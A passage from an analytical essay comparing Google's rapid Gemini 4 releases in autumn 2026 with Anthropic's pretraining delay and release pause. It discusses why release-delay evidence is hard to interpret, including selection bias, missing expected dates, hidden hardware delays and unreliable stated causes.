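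Kavukcuoglu said in September that he wanted to release an early result of post-training as soon as possible and then improve it in quick steps. Google roughly followed that plan. It released Carbon, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called the company's strongest model, on October 28, and replaced Argon with Neon on November 18. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Google missed its June date by months, then hurried out a model that it intended to improve soon afterward.

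The cancellation lengthened the interval between Google's flagship releases, but the interval between major versions stayed the same. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and customers waited about eight months for the next flagship. A June launch would have split that wait into two intervals of about four months. Gemini 4 reached general release about 11 months after Gemini 3, the same interval as between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3.

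### Google and Anthropic in autumn 2026

Google was therefore speeding up its launches in the same season that Anthropic announced its delays. The dates overlap less than this suggests, however, which makes the two cases less useful as a comparison between a company that went ahead and one that held back.

| Date in 2026 | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 22 | | Opus 5.5 released |
| Sep 30 | Argon goes to selected partners | |
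| Mid-Oct | Argon released generally | |
| Oct 26 | | Prospectus discloses delay to pretraining |
| Oct 28 | Carbon released | |
| Nov 9 | | Fable 5.2 released |
| Nov 18 | Neon released | |
| Nov 30 | | Pause on general release of new frontier models announced |

All of these Google launches came before Anthropic announced its pause on general release, and Anthropic was still selling new models for most of the period. Fable 5.2 was up to 30% faster than its predecessor and about 20% cheaper, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. The delay to pretraining could not affect releases until 2027.

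Google did not hold back finished models in response to Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining. It released Carbon two days after Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay, and Neon three weeks after that. Both models must have been close to completion by then, so these dates don't show whether Google would start its next training run earlier or later because of what Anthropic did.

Google also took precautions with Argon. It took part in the US government's voluntary review before release and let only selected partners use the model for the first two weeks. The autumn's launches differed in timing partly because Google had finished its precautions for Argon, while the other company said it still needed better tools to detect misuse.

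In September, Google's best released model scored 34.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 57.6 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Two months later, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reported a score of 61 for Neon, which placed it third overall. If the index did not change much, Google closed a gap of almost 24 points while Anthropic was still launching new models. Most of Google's recovery therefore had nothing to do with Anthropic's pause. The September gap also exaggerated Google's weakness, because its best released model was a small Flash model and its staff were already using Gemini 4.

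Google's position changed within a few months that autumn, which supports Amodei's argument that six weeks matters in a close race. But we can't tell from this how much of a lead a company loses by waiting six weeks, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have trained and released without the wait.

The common method of subtracting the change in one company's release rate from the change in the other's would give a misleading estimate of such an effect here, because it assumes that both companies would have followed similar trends without the delay. Google went from no new flagship in eight months to several in seven weeks. If Anthropic released nothing for the next seven weeks, the calculation would count Google's recovery from its own failed launch as part of the effect of Anthropic's caution.

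Google and Anthropic also differ in resources. Google designs its own accelerators and had lost senior Gemini staff, while Anthropic relies on other companies' chips and had moved staff to safety work. OpenAI would be a better comparison in some respects because it has released models more steadily, but it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra that September. A fairer test would compare the dates of several base models from each company before and after the delay, which will take at least another year.

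### What case evidence leaves out

Late launches attract more attention than punctual ones. Suppose a company releases 20 models, four of them three months late and the rest on time. If reporters write only about those four, the average reported delay is three months, but the average across all 20 is about 18 days. Cases like GPT-4.5 and Behemoth show how long a delay can last, but they can't be used to estimate how often delays happen.

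Measuring a slip also requires an expected date, and companies rarely announce one. Pichai's public promise of a June release is unusually clear. The dates for Behemoth and GPT-5.2 came from leaks, and internal plans may include optimistic targets that managers never expected to meet. A company that quietly schedules three extra months for testing would appear to be on time, even though its model took as long as one that was delayed by three months.

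Many hardware delays are probably invisible to outsiders. If a shipment of chips arrives late, a company can postpone pretraining before anyone outside knows about the model, or train a smaller model with the chips it has, and neither choice produces a missed launch date. A disappointing training result comes later, when staff, partners and customers may already expect a release. The long slips from training problems therefore show only that hardware has caused fewer long delays that outsiders could see. Hardware may still affect the overall interval at least as much.

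The stated cause of a delay can also be unreliable. A company may prefer to describe a delay as caution or a change of priorities rather than admit that a model performed badly. Mills notes a press report that some Google employees found Gemini 4 lacking in internal tests, but Google called the report inaccurate. Unnamed employees can have motives of their own, and most see only part of a project. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic is sometimes forced into good or bad decisions in ways that are not obvious. A company can also give one true cause for a delay and leave out another.

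Even a complete and honest account of a delay might not identify a single cause. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI faced training split across clusters, software faults, limited data and a finished model that was expensive to serve. Solving one of these problems might have saved months, or might only have exposed the next one sooner. To find out which problem determined the schedule, outsiders would need to know when each one stopped work on the model and whether the next base model had to wait for the same people or chips.
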